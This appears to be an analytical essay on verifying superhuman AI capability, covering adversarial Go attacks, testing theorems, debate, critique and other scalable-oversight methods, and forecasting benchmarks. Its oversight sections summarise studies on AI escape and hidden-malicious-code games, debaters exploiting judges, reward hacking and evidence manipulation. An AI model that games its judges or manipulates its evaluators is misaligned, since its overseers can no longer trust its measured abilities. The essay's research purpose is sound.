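The defences did make attacks harder. The newly trained attacker that won 81% of its games against a lightly searching KataGo won only 4% when KataGo searched 4,096 positions. Tseng and colleagues also found that defending against any one fixed attack took little computing. But finding another attack often took little computing too, in one case less than 5% of what was used to train KataGo. Nearly all the reliable attacks were variants of the same ring.

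The Go program KataGo is a problem for the view that results are enough. Years of wins and professional use had not shown that it misjudged a shape that novices can learn to handle. An evaluator with only the match record would have called its play superhuman without qualification, and somebody relying on the program in a contest with money at stake would have run a serious risk of losing.

But results also revealed the weakness. KataGo lost, and anyone could count the losses without understanding how it worked or trusting an expert's opinion of its style. Earlier matches had lacked an opponent that was trying to make it fail. The old match record still supports the claim that KataGo beats any human who plays normal Go, but the losses showed that a human can beat it.

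### What a finite test can certify

In *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests*, Wu, Sima and Szpankowski (2026) prove two theorems that bear on the difference between these claims. Both concern an evaluator who can question a system and see how it does, but can't look inside it or retrain it.

The first theorem is good news for evaluators. Suppose the evaluator wants to know a system's average performance in each of m settings, such as different hospitals, to within a margin ε, and accepts a probability δ of being wrong. A suitable test needs a number of questions n of the order of

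n ≈ (1 + V) · log(m/δ) / ε²,

where V measures how little the settings have in common. In a single setting V is zero, and the standard statistical bound says that about 2,050 randomly drawn questions are enough to estimate the average score to within three percentage points with 95% confidence. The figure doesn't depend on how clever the system is or how many possible questions there are. When the settings are unrelated, however, the evaluator can do little better than test each one separately.

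The second theorem concerns correctness on every case. Take a task with 2^k possible inputs, and suppose the evaluator wants to count the inputs on which the system fails, to within M. If she can make only T tests, and

T(2M + 1) ≤ 2^(k−2),

then no method of choosing the tests will reliably give her the count, even if she picks each test in the light of the earlier answers. Here "reliably" means at least two times in three.

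To prove this, suppose a coin toss decides whether she tests a perfect system or one that fails only on a randomly placed block of 2M + 1 consecutive inputs. By the inequality, her tests miss the block with probability at least 3/4, and when they do, she sees no failures from either system. If she then reports M failures or fewer, she is wrong about the faulty system, and if she reports more, she is wrong about the perfect one. Since the two systems are equally likely, she errs with probability at least 3/8.

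For example, there are 2^40, or about 1.1 trillion, addition problems with two whole numbers below 1,048,576. By this theorem, 137,000 tests cannot reliably distinguish a system that gets them all right from one that gets two million wrong.

The faulty system in this example is still right more than 99.999% of the time, and defenders of the view can fairly reply that capability claims are often claims about averages. A weather service can be skilful without being right every day, and an Elo rating is only a prediction of an average score. A hospital deciding whether an AI reads scans better than its radiologists needs to know how many patients each would misdiagnose. The first theorem implies that it can find out with reasonable effort, provided it has a way to learn the true diagnoses.

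This reply works when the test cases come from the same source as the cases the system will meet in use. In Go it stopped working when the opponent began choosing the cases. KataGo's average against ordinary players was a poor guide to its average against players who knew about the ring. Any system that faces people who want it to fail, such as a fraud detector, has the same problem.

The second theorem is also less discouraging in practice than on paper, because it allows the failures to occur on any inputs. Wu and colleagues point out that errors can't be hidden this way in some families of systems. If a system must follow one of a certain set of simple arithmetic rules, any wrong rule gives the wrong answer on exactly half the inputs, so ten random tests will almost certainly expose it. KataGo's errors weren't hidden at random either. The attackers improved step by step from partial successes,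 and this kind of search can find a weakness that random testing would miss.

The strongest support for the view comes from applying the two theorems to motives. Claims about capability are often claims about averages, which a finite test can certify. Without some further assumption about the system, testing from outside can't certify that it would never turn on its users. But the same is true of the upper bounds on capability that safety policies need. The theorem doesn't cover Hubinger's method of fine-tuning a model on the dangerous task, because that method changes the system instead of only questioning it.

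## The view that AI assistance can keep human judgment reliable

Many alignment researchers think that experts with help, mostly from other AI systems, will still be able to judge work without measurable results once AI systems surpass them. On this view, capabilities will stay easier to verify than motives only if evaluators' methods keep up with the systems.

Jan Leike, an alignment researcher, has long argued, like Christiano, that evaluating work is generally easier than producing it, which would let a person judge a system somewhat more capable than she is. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, describe this assumption as fundamental to using weaker models to align stronger ones. They add that when a critique is hard to evaluate, a critique of the critique can help. If each task is a little easier than the one before,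 the judge should eventually reach one she can do.

The helpers should improve along with the systems. If a developer can build a model that writes better legal advice than any lawyer, it can probably build one that finds flaws in legal advice that no lawyer would find. The judge then only has to decide whether a flaw the helper points out is real. The weak point is the helper, which may be mistaken or dishonest.

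### Practising where experts still know the answer

In 2021 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher on AI risk, proposed that people practise overseeing models that are only narrowly superhuman, meaning better than their overseers at a particular task. Researchers call this design sandwiching, because the model's ability lies between that of ordinary people and that of experts. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) illustrates it with medical advice. A large language model has been trained on more medical research than any doctor has read, but also on more false medical claims. People with no medical training try to get reliable advice from it without consulting a doctor or a textbook, and doctors grade the results only at the end. If non-experts came to succeed at the first attempt on many different tasks, that would be some reason to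 trust their method when no expert is good enough to grade the results.

Bowman and his colleagues ran a simplified version at the AI company Anthropic. Five people answered specialised exam questions. Five others answered questions about stories of around 5,000 words, with five minutes per question, which was too little time to read the story. The participants answered 100 questions alone and another 100 with a chat model that they could question freely.

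| | Exam questions | Timed reading |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57% | 49% |
| Model alone, best method | 66% | 67% |
| People with the model | 75% | 77% |
| Vote of four people with the model | 78% | 86% |
| Experts, or readers with no time limit (earlier estimates) | 90% | 94% |

With the model's help, the participants did better than either they or the model alone, so they must have caught some of its mistakes. They cleared the conversation and asked again, asked about each possible answer as a separate true-or-false question, and requested quotations they could look up in the story. They learned to trust the model on facts and to distrust its arithmetic and long chains of reasoning.

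The experiment was easier than the real problem because participants saw the correct answer after each question and could learn which tricks worked. Bowman and colleagues also left out one person from each group who had scored above 80% without help. Even when the voters had the greatest possible confidence in an answer, they were wrong 19% of the time on the exam questions and 12% on the stories. A team like this could show that a weak model has more knowledge than its direct answers show, but it would misjudge a system that was right 95% of the time.

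The survey *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) raises a more general difficulty. People by definition struggle to evaluate the tasks that need scalable oversight, so they will also struggle to confirm that an oversight method works on those tasks. If a system trained this way seems to be misbehaving, its overseer can't easily tell whether the system or her own judgment is at fault. Sandwiching avoids this problem only if success with non-experts carries over to experts. There is reason to doubt this, because the participants lacked knowledge that other people had already written down, while an expert judging a superhuman system may lack knowledge that no human has.

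### Critiques

The simplest kind of help is a model that points out flaws. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) cites findings by Saunders et al. (2022) and McAleese et al. (2024) that model-written critiques helped people find flaws in summaries and computer code. The models also sometimes invented problems. Saunders et al. found that larger models produced work that was harder to criticise but were also better critics. Whether judges can keep up depends on which of these effects is larger, and the second may not be.

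Elasky and colleagues tested critiques on programming problems and visual logic puzzles, where they could check every answer. A strong model proposed a solution, a second copy of it agreed or disagreed and gave reasons, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. In the comparison condition, the judge saw only the proposer's defence of its own solution. The researchers scored judges with macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising correct and wrong solutions, so a judge that approves everything does badly.

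The critic raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points in three of the five pairs of models and made no difference in the other two. Some of the gaps in skill between the models were large. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 62.5% of the puzzles alone and its judge, Gemini 3 Flash, solved 12.5%, yet the critic improved the judge's score by 14 points. Most of the benefit came from judges approving fewer wrong solutions. More rounds of argument after the first critique brought no measurable improvement.

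In the two pairs where critics didn't help, the critics were hardly better than the judges at telling right solutions from wrong ones. The judges in those pairs also checked the solutions much less once they had a critic's opinion, and simply summarised it. Human judges may well do the same with an impressive assistant, although five pairs are too few to establish a rule.

The successful critics often gave the judge something specific to check, such as an input on which the program would fail. This turned a matter of judgment into a small outcome check, and it isn't clear what the equivalent would be for a legal strategy or a plan to reorganise a company. Elasky and colleagues say they have not tested fields without automatic checks. A critique also gives better evidence against a piece of work than for it. If the critic finds nothing wrong, the work may be excellent or it may have a flaw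 the critic can't find, and an evaluator who wants to show that a system is superhuman needs to know which.

### Debate

Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018 that two equally capable models should argue for opposite answers, with a human or a weaker model picking the winner. Each debater gains by exposing the other's errors, and they hoped that lying convincingly would be harder than refuting a lie. In their early experiments, debaters revealed information about images that the judge could see only in part, which helped the judge classify them more accurately.

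Khan and colleagues ran the best-known test with language models. They gave a judge difficult questions about science-fiction stories, each with two possible answers, but not the stories themselves. Two copies of GPT-4 Turbo, which had read the story, argued for one answer each over three rounds. They could quote from the story, and a program marked the genuine quotations for the judge. In a comparison called consultancy, the judge heard a single adviser, who argued for the wrong answer half the time.

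| | Human judges | AI judges |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 60% | 48% |
| One adviser | 78% | 54% |
| Debate | 88% | 76% |

With debate, human judges who had not read the stories did almost as well as people who had, who scored about 89% in earlier research. Judges could also tell fairly well when they were right. When Khan and colleagues kept only the answers given with at least 75% confidence, 65% of the questions remained, and 94% of those answers were correct.

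The researchers then made the models more persuasive by having each write up to 16 versions of its argument and choosing the one that another model rated most convincing. Judges became more accurate as the debaters became more persuasive, but less accurate as a lone adviser did. This is probably the most important result for the view, because people fear persuasive skill in a superhuman system, and here an opponent with the same skill made it useful. Most people now use AI by deciding whether to accept one model's answer. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that this puts them in the position of the judge with a single adviser.

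But the only disadvantage the judges in Khan's experiment had was that they had not read the story. They could reason about it as well as anyone, and the quotation tool gave them evidence they could trust. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that without the tool, a debater could invent a plot in which its answer was correct. Kenton and colleagues (2024) gave judges the same information as the debaters in several kinds of task, and found smaller and less consistent gains.

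In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested debate on people who knew little about the subject and often held false beliefs about it. The debates covered ten scientific and technological topics, such as mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules). In each debate, two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 defended opposite claims, with no marked quotations. Judges were right 41% of the time before reading a debate and 58% after. Among people who questioned a single adviser, accuracy went from 51% to 49%.

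The debate group started ten points below the other group, apparently by chance, so some of its improvement may be a return to the average. After the debate, its members still got more than 40% of the two-choice questions wrong. Groups did better when they voted, with more weight for the more confident members, rising from 46% to 65% correct. Discussing the debate with one another did not improve on people's individual decisions.

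Results for AI judges varied by model. Debate raised the accuracy of GPT-5.2 from 85% to 90% but lowered that of Gemma-3-4B, a much smaller model, from 72% to 48%. Carro and colleagues also describe recent work that uses debate to train models. Kenton and co-workers (2026) found that such training reduced reward hacking (getting a high score by exploiting faults in the scoring) compared with a standard method that relies on AI feedback. Wells and co-workers (2026) found that it improved mathematical reasoning, though the debaters also learned to exploit the judge. Because evaluators use the judge's verdict to measure ability, a debater that exploits the judge would appear more capable than it is.

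### A flaw that neither debater can find

Debate has a theoretical problem that would remain even if every judge were careful. In some versions, a debater supports a large claim by breaking it into smaller ones, and the opponent picks one to dispute. They repeat this until they reach a claim simple enough for the judge to check. The method depends on whether the opponent can find the false claim.

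Suppose a dishonest debater argues that a reactor design is safe using 100 smaller claims, exactly one of which is false. The opposing debater has good reason to think the design is unsafe but can't work out which claim is wrong, and picking one at random gives only a 1% chance of finding it. This is the obfuscated-arguments problem, and the dishonest debater doesn't need to know where the flaw is. A judge would see 100 plausible steps and an opponent who can't say what is wrong with any of them, just as she would if the argument were sound.

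Brown-Cohen and colleagues offer a reply in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025). One debater, the prover, still breaks the claim into parts. The other, the estimator, now gives a probability that each part is true instead of having to find the false one. In the reactor example, she could give every claim a 99% probability. If the claims were independent, the chance that all 100 were true would be 0.99^100, or about 37%, so she can consistently doubt the conclusion while believing each step. Roughly speaking, the prover can now gain only by showing that one of her figures is wrong, and he can't do this if he doesn't know which claim is false. If he breaks one claim into 100 more and hides a flaw among them, her estimate will be off by at most one part in 10,000.

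The reply is a mathematical proof about idealised debaters, who are rewarded in every round and play well. It shows that an honest debater who is no cleverer than her opponent need not lose because of a hidden flaw. The proof would not help a judge who couldn't check even the smallest claims. For example, a claim that a company's customers will forgive a price rise may not break down into parts that a judge can check the way engineers can test a valve.

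### Learning from a weaker teacher

In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Burns and colleagues tested whether a strong model trained on a weaker model's answers could outperform the weaker model. The weak model stood in for human experts supervising a superhuman system. The strong model could outperform the weak one, possibly because the weak model's answers drew out knowledge that the strong model already had.

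*The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) helps explain why this can happen. It proves that, under certain assumptions, the student's error is lower than the teacher's by at least the amount they disagree. Suppose two questions both have the answer 5, and the student knows that the answers are equal but not what they are. The teacher answers 4 and 7, so its average squared error is (1 + 4)/2 = 2.5. The student can't match both answers, so it gives their average, 5.5, each time. Its average squared difference from the teacher is 2.25, and its own squared error is 0.25, exactly the teacher's error minus the disagreement.

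If the teacher's answers are both two points higher, at 6 and 9, the student's answer is 7.5, and its squared error of 6.25 is still lower than the teacher's average of 8.5. But averaging removes only the difference between the teacher's two mistakes and keeps the error they share. In the scan example, it would remove errors caused by lapses of attention but not those caused by a blind spot all radiologists share. According to the paper, a strong model trained too long on weak answers will also start to copy their mistakes.

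Weak-to-strong training can therefore produce a better system, and perhaps a better grader, without anyone knowing how much better. When student and teacher disagree, an evaluator has to decide which is right. She can't use the proof to decide unless she knows that its assumptions hold, and she would usually need the correct answers to check them.

### Specialists who can only rule answers out

Sometimes no single expert can grade a system because its work crosses several fields. Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision*, observe that a cardiologist who can't name a patient's illness may still be able to say that it isn't heart disease. They show how to estimate a system's accuracy from such answers.

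Suppose a hospital tests an AI on 400 patients, each with a disease of the heart, lungs, nerves or blood. For each patient, it picks one of four specialists at random and asks only whether the illness belongs to her field. The answer will be yes about 100 times, which settles the diagnosis, and no about 300 times, which rules out one of the four options. If the AI is wrong in one of these 300 cases, it has chosen one of three incorrect options, and the specialist has ruled out one of those three at random, so she catches about a third of its errors. If the AI chose the ruled-out option in 24 of the 300 cases, it probably made about 72 errors in them, for an accuracy of about 76%.

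With K options, if q is the share of cases in which the system avoided the option ruled out, the estimated accuracy is

A = (K − 1)q − (K − 2).

Here q is 0.92, so A = 3 × 0.92 − 2 = 0.76. Ruling out an option gives less information than naming the right one, so the hospital needs more answers for the same precision, by a factor of 1 + (K − 2)/A, or about 3.6 here. The estimate from the 300 cases has a margin of error of about nine percentage points. Adding the 100 cases in which a specialist said yes reduces it to about six.

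Yin and colleagues tried this on standard test questions by generating the specialists' answers from the answer key. For a small OpenAI model on one set of exam questions, the combined estimate averaged 78.0%, matching the score from the full key. On a smaller set of graduate-level science questions, the combined estimate was 65%, compared with 60% from the full key. On a set of Japanese company reports with 16 possible industries, estimates from ruled-out options alone were very unstable.

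These experiments confirm the arithmetic, but they couldn't test whether real specialists rule out options correctly. The formula multiplies small mistakes. If 2% of the options that specialists rule out are correct, a perfect system will appear 94% accurate with four options and only 70% accurate with 16. The method works when a system knows more fields than any one person but each specialist is still reliable in her own. If the system is also better than the cardiologist at cardiology, her mistaken exclusions will count against it, as the panel's missed cancers did in the thousand scans. The task must also have a fixed list of possible answers, which most research plans and legal strategies do not.

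### How the help weakens as the gap widens

Most of these experiments compare judges and systems at one or two levels of ability. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) measured how oversight success changes across many levels in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*. They had language models play four games in which an overseer tries to stop an opponent. Depending on the game, the overseer judges a debate, looks for a killer hidden among villagers, searches a program for a secret malicious feature, or tries to prevent an AI from escaping a fictional company. The researchers gave each model separate Elo ratings as overseer and as opponent in each game, and compared these with its general rating on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between models' answers.

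Skill at a game generally rose linearly with general ability, but at different rates for the two sides. In debates on one set of questions, stronger debaters were no better at misleading the judge, while stronger judges were better at finding the truth, which is encouraging for the view. But in the program game, general ability helped the attackers more than the overseers.

Engels and colleagues also studied stepwise oversight, in which a trusted model checks a somewhat stronger one, which then checks one stronger still. Suppose an overseer has a 400-point lead in some game over an opponent of equal general ability, and each point of general ability is worth one point in the game to either side. Against an opponent 800 points more able, the overseer trails by 400 and succeeds 9% of the time. With four steps of 200 points, the overseer leads by 200 at each step and succeeds 76% of the time.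 But all four steps have to succeed, and the chance of that is 0.76^4, or 33%. With eight steps, the chance falls to 27%. Against an opponent 1,600 points more able, even the best plan succeeds only 11% of the time.

From the curves they fitted to their own games, Engels and colleagues estimated the best achievable success when the opponent's general rating is 400 points higher:

| Game | Overseer succeeds |
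|---|---|
| Judging a debate | 51.7% |
| Finding the hidden killer | 13.5% |
| Finding malicious code | 10.0% |
| Preventing an escape | 9.4% |

Debate looks much the best, but a judge would be right half the time by tossing a coin, so debate gave the judge almost no help at this gap. The estimate is less discouraging than it looks because the judges had no access to the source texts and no tool for checking quotations, and Khan's human judges did far better with such a tool. Even so, the estimate suggests that debate works mainly by bringing out evidence the judge can check, and that it can't make up for a large difference in skill. It is natural to want to replace human judges with stronger AI ones, but Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* that automated feedback becomes more prone to correlated errors as it depends less on independent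 evidence.

The other three games are closer to tests of motive, since the overseer has to detect or stop a player with hostile aims. Engels and colleagues could score the overseer only because they had told each model which side to play. If a system had acquired a hidden aim in training, nobody would know the correct answer, so nobody could score its overseers. Evaluators can still test a method of judging ability on older tasks whose answers experts know, although they can't be sure it will keep working on tasks beyond those.

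## Which fields have answers that do not depend on expert opinion

The three views disagree mostly about how much important work people can check without relying on experts. For a particular field, it helps to ask whether the work ever produces an outcome that settles how good it was, how soon that outcome arrives, how much luck affects it, and whether somebody has to follow the AI's advice before any outcome appears. The table gives rough answers for the fields that come up most often in this debate.

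| Field | What settles the matter | How soon | Role of luck | Must someone follow the advice first? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Games | The result | Minutes to hours | Small | No |
| Software | Whether the program works | Seconds, but years for ease of upkeep | Small | No |
| Forecasting | The event | Days to decades | Large | No |
| Medical diagnosis | The course of the disease | Days to years | Moderate | No |
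| Medical treatment | The patient's recovery | Days to years | Large | Yes |
| Business strategy | Profits, in part | Years | Very large | Yes |
| Military strategy | The war, if there is one | Years, or never | Very large | Yes |
| Research judgment | Later findings, sometimes | Months to decades | Large | Usually |
| Moral advice | Nothing that all sides accept | Never | Does not apply | Usually |

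Elo ratings and working exploits show how to check skill by outcomes in games and most software. Forecasting skill is harder to check this way because luck plays a large part. AI systems also seem to have recently matched the best human forecasters, so forecasting shows how well people can measure skill when AI reaches that level.

### Telling two forecasters apart

Evaluators usually compare forecasters by Brier score, the measure also used for weather forecasts. Lower scores are better. Suppose an event has a 50% chance of happening, and one forecaster says 50% while another says 60%. The first scores 0.25 either way. The second scores 0.16 if the event happens and 0.36 if it doesn't, an average of 0.26. The first forecaster's score is better by 0.01 on average, but on any single question it is either 0.09 worse or 0.11 better. Both results are 0.1 from the average, so the difference between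 the two scores has a standard deviation of 0.1.

The number of questions needed to detect an average difference d with standard deviation s is about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (s/d)².

Using 1.96 limits the risk of declaring a difference that doesn't exist to 5%, and using 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting one that does. With an average difference d of 0.01 and a standard deviation s of 0.1, n is (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.1/0.01)², or about 780 resolved questions. If the second forecaster had said 55%, the average difference would shrink to 0.0025 and the standard deviation to 0.05, and the test would need about 3,100 questions.

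An average score can also hide which skill a forecaster has. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical test that is half coin-toss questions and half rare events with a 5% chance. A forecaster who predicts every rare event perfectly but does no better than chance on the coin tosses scores 0.125 (lower is better). One who knows only the base rate of the rare events but lowers her coin-toss score from 0.25 to 0.15 gets about 0.1, which looks better. Someone worried about rare disasters would prefer the first forecaster.

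It is also unclear how much better than the best humans a forecaster could be. Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* discusses a 2010 study in which prediction markets, where people bet on events, beat simple statistical models by only 3% on sports and 6% on film revenues. One reading is that the rest is unpredictable, so AI forecasters will level off near the human best. The essay gives this reading about a 30% chance, partly because leagues design sports to be hard to predict. If it is right, evaluators would have trouble showing that a forecaster was superhuman, because its advantage over the best humans would be small.

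### How people test AI forecasters now

ForecastBench, a test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, asks about events that have not happened yet. Some of its questions come from prediction markets, and others come from databases of things such as share prices and armed conflicts. The institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that, in July 2026, several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. For the leading system, from the company Cassi AI, a test of equal accuracy gave a p-value of 0.41, meaning that chance alone would often produce a gap as large as the one observed. But failing to find a difference is weak evidence that none exists, especially when detecting a small one takes hundreds of questions. The institute describes the result as parity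 and doesn't claim that the AI systems are better.

The human predictions are also old. Superforecasters made them in 2024, on other questions, so the institute adjusts for difficulty to compare them with today's systems. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that continuously improving AI systems are being compared with a fixed human baseline. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the answer, but the institute concedes that its adjustment grows less reliable with time and plans a new round with superforecasters this autumn. In Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, one superforecaster adds that, with several systems entering every two weeks, one will eventually beat the human score by luck.

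Copying is a more serious worry. ForecastBench gives forecasters the market's current price with each market question, so a system that repeated the price would look skilled without forecasting anything. Dominus (2026) found in *The Copier Line* that by 11 August, 442 of the 527 forecasters tested had scored worse than the price they were given. None had beaten it once Dominus corrected for the number of tests, though Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest. Paleka and colleagues had proposed that benchmarks should measure how much a system improves on the human crowd. By that standard no one, including the superforecasters, has yet shown skill on the market questions. The database questions come with no price to copy, and in preliminary results 17 AI submissions rank above the superforecasters on them. Some superforecasters fairly complain that these questions reward access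 to data more than judgment, but a system's declared tools are part of its capability.

Forecasting contests give another kind of evidence. When the forecasting platform Metaculus (2026) launched a live test in February, its professional forecasters still led the AI systems, and it projected that AI would overtake them by mid-2027. The Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that an AI won the platform's seasonal cup for the first time on 5 September, and that other AIs came second and fifth. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), written by a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, compares such results to exhibition matches.

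Profits are easy to check but hard to interpret, because they can come from luck. The Hindustan Times reports that a developer at Preseen, the same forecasting company, turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on the prediction market Kalshi. A gambler betting at fair prices would have at most a 1 in 55,000 chance of doing this. If 500,000 people tried, we could expect up to nine to succeed by luck, and we would hear about them rather than the others.

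### Testing on the past

Waiting for events is slow, so developers often test a new system on past questions, asking it to forecast as if it did not know the answers. Paleka and colleagues list ways these tests go wrong.

When a forecasting test uses only questions that have already resolved, the choice of questions can reveal the answers. Suppose someone asked in 2021 whether Queen Elizabeth would live to 100, which she would have done in 2026. If a developer includes this question in a 2025 test because it has already resolved, the answer must be no. At least 3.8% of the questions in one published test, and at least 10% in another, had answers that could be inferred this way. In one dataset of questions that researchers generated from old news stories, even weak classifiers could answer more than 80% correctly.

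Search results can also reflect later events, even when limited to older pages. Paleka and colleagues searched for "jan 6" among pages dated before 2020 and got results about American politics, though the date had no special political meaning until the 2021 attack on the US Capitol. The official date at which a model's knowledge ends is also unreliable. GPT-4o answered that it had no information about a November 2023 meeting between Presidents Biden and Xi, but gave the meeting's date when its instructions listed that month as its cutoff. Paleka and colleagues note that the date may have been a guess, since newspapers had already discussed a possible visit.

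Live tests can also reward overconfidence. If ten questions all depend on an election with even odds, a forecaster who honestly says 50% each time scores 0.25. One who picks a winner and answers with certainty scores 0 half the time and 1 the other half, a worse average of 0.5, but she ranks first whenever her guess is right. With many systems competing, the winner is likely to be one that took this sort of risk. Paleka and colleagues recommend testing over several separate periods, which makes it harder for a system to rank first through one lucky bet.

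People can measure forecasting skill without being good forecasters, but they need hundreds of questions, time to wait for the outcomes, and care to keep answers from leaking to the forecaster. This supports the view that results are enough to verify a capability, at least for events that resolve within a few months.

### From forecasts to advice

Advice is harder to score than a forecast because it contains two forecasts, one about what will happen if somebody follows it and one about what will happen if they don't, and at most one can be checked.

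Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* says little is known about how well AI systems answer conditional questions ("if this happens, how likely is that?"). When the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year before the article, they did significantly worse on these than on ordinary questions. Even a correct conditional forecast may not help a decision-maker, who wants to know what a decision would cause. For example, companies that cut their prices may go on to lose customers, but perhaps they cut prices because they were already losing them.

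The institute is trying to measure this with Freeciv, a computer strategy game. Researchers can load a saved game, change one thing and play on many times to see what the change caused. However, a game has fixed rules. Military exercises also replay battles, but their rules come from what the designers believe about war, so a superhuman general who had found a flaw in those beliefs would lose points for acting on that discovery.

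In medicine, trials solve much of the problem. If a standard treatment cures 50% of patients and a new one cures 60%, the same statistical standard calls for about 770 patients, divided at random between the two. A large hospital system can find that many. But the trial requires doctors willing to try the treatment, which was the difficulty with the AI whose drug recommendations they refused.

Ten-year strategic advice fails on nearly every count. A company that made five major decisions a year would need more than 150 years to reach 780 cases, and then another decade for the last ones to resolve. An AI could advise 800 companies in an afternoon, so volume is no longer the obstacle. The results would still arrive after ten years, when its developer would long since have replaced it. They would also be related to one another, because the same recession or war would affect most of the companies.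 If the correlation between any two results is r, then n results carry roughly as much information as

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent ones. With n at 800 and r at only 0.05, that comes to about 20. Twenty cases could expose terrible advice, but they could not show that a system was somewhat better than the best human strategist.

Long-range forecasts have the same defect. In Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, an AI forecaster gave a 7% chance that colds and similar infections in the United States would halve by 2040. Nobody can score that forecast for years, and a single score will then give almost no evidence of the forecaster's skill.

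### Research judgment

Research varies in how much its answers depend on expert opinion. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about AI risk, divides research into three kinds by how people evaluate it. In "number-go-up" research, the only question is whether some quantity improved. Normal science, such as biology, involves vaguer questions, like whether an experiment was well designed, but new data or mathematics can correct people's answers. Conceptual research, such as philosophy and predictions about the distant future, has neither kind of correction available when people judge it, so they rely on thinking and arguing.

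Carlsmith classifies research by how its results can be checked, not by how difficult or creative the work is. Einstein's theory of relativity was a great conceptual advance, but astronomers could test its predictions, so it doesn't count as conceptual research in his sense. He thinks humans have a good record of evaluating normal science and a weak one with conceptual work, where disagreements last much longer. This suggests that physicists might recognise a discovery by a superhuman AI that none of them could have made, provided it predicts something they can measure.

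He also distinguishes judging a piece of work from judging the process that produced it. A detective may believe a detailed, consistent alibi on the assumption that the suspect couldn't have invented it, but the same alibi from a superintelligence would be weak evidence. Evaluators can study the process by training a system on easy physics problems and testing whether the skill extends to harder ones they can still mark. The results are evidence of how the system will do on problems they can't mark. Carlsmith admits that this method fails if the system deliberately manipulates the evidence, so here too measuring ability can depend on knowing motives.

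He is mostly concerned with AI at the level of the best human researchers, whose work ought to be easier to judge than superhuman work. But people find even less advanced research hard to grade. In two experiments, NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, had two committees review the same papers. The committees disagreed on whether to accept about a quarter of them, and a second committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. A developer can also submit many papers and mention only the successes. If a weak paper has a 10% chance of acceptance, 20 such papers have an 88% chance of at least one acceptance.

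Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, therefore tried a different check. They gave agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 the main questions from two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of model use and extra computing for experiments. The human researchers, who had spent months on the same questions, graded the agents' papers and gave one a 2 out of 6 and the other a 1, both clear rejections.

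The agents did all the engineering themselves, including running hundreds of experiments and repairing their own computing setups, except for one software fault that the researchers fixed. But they dropped their most ambitious ideas after small, weak tests and presented the failures as findings. One agent tried a few ways to detect a problem from a model's internal signals and concluded that no such signal existed, which its reviewer called a "proof by example" fallacy. A run with another company's model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed in much the same way. Kirgis and colleagues do cite several cases of agents beating human experts on narrower research tasks with automatic scoring. AI research therefore already includes both work that outcome checks can grade and work that they can't.

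Expert judgment worked in this experiment because the authors knew more than the agents did. The authors also had their own preferred approaches and knew that an AI had written the papers. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge this bias, but it probably made little difference with work this poor. The bias would matter more with a superhuman agent. If the agent had found a better approach than the authors', they would have been in the position of the grandmasters who marked down a chess engine's strange move.

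The agents also got reviews from AI tools and from copies of their own model. In about fifteen rounds, the copies never recommended acceptance. They raised many of the same objections as the human reviewers, which is promising, but both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejects everything would have reached the same verdicts. To test whether these reviewers can recognise good research, evaluators would need good research by AI agents.

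### Moral advice

Moral advice is the hardest case, though parts of it are ordinary forecasts. Suppose a woman asks an AI whether to move her mother into a nursing home. The AI can predict how the mother's health will change, and that prediction can later be checked. But no later event will settle whether the woman owed her mother more than a nursing home. Asking her a year later whether she is glad she took the advice measures her satisfaction, which flattering advice might raise as much as good advice would.

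Carlsmith notes that philosophers often agree on whether an argument is good even when they disagree about its conclusion. Evaluators can therefore use philosophers' judgment to check an AI's arguments up to about the philosophers' own level. Above that level, a superhuman moral adviser and a bad one would both sometimes disagree with the best philosophers, and no outcome would ever show evaluators which was which.

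### How a novice can judge an expert

Someone who can't check an answer can still ask whether its source deserves trust. In *Experts*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) lists five kinds of evidence that a novice could reasonably use to choose between two experts who disagree: the experts' arguments, the agreement of other experts, assessments by people qualified to judge them (including degrees and other credentials), signs of bias, and past track records. Most of these are weaker evidence when the expert is an AI.

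A novice usually can't follow experts' arguments well enough to assess them directly, but she may notice that one expert answers every objection while another doesn't. Goldman thinks this is some evidence of greater expertise. He also counts quick, smooth replies as a weak sign, but warns that skilled debaters can fake it. Language models reply quickly and smoothly on almost any subject, so in their case this is almost no evidence of expertise.

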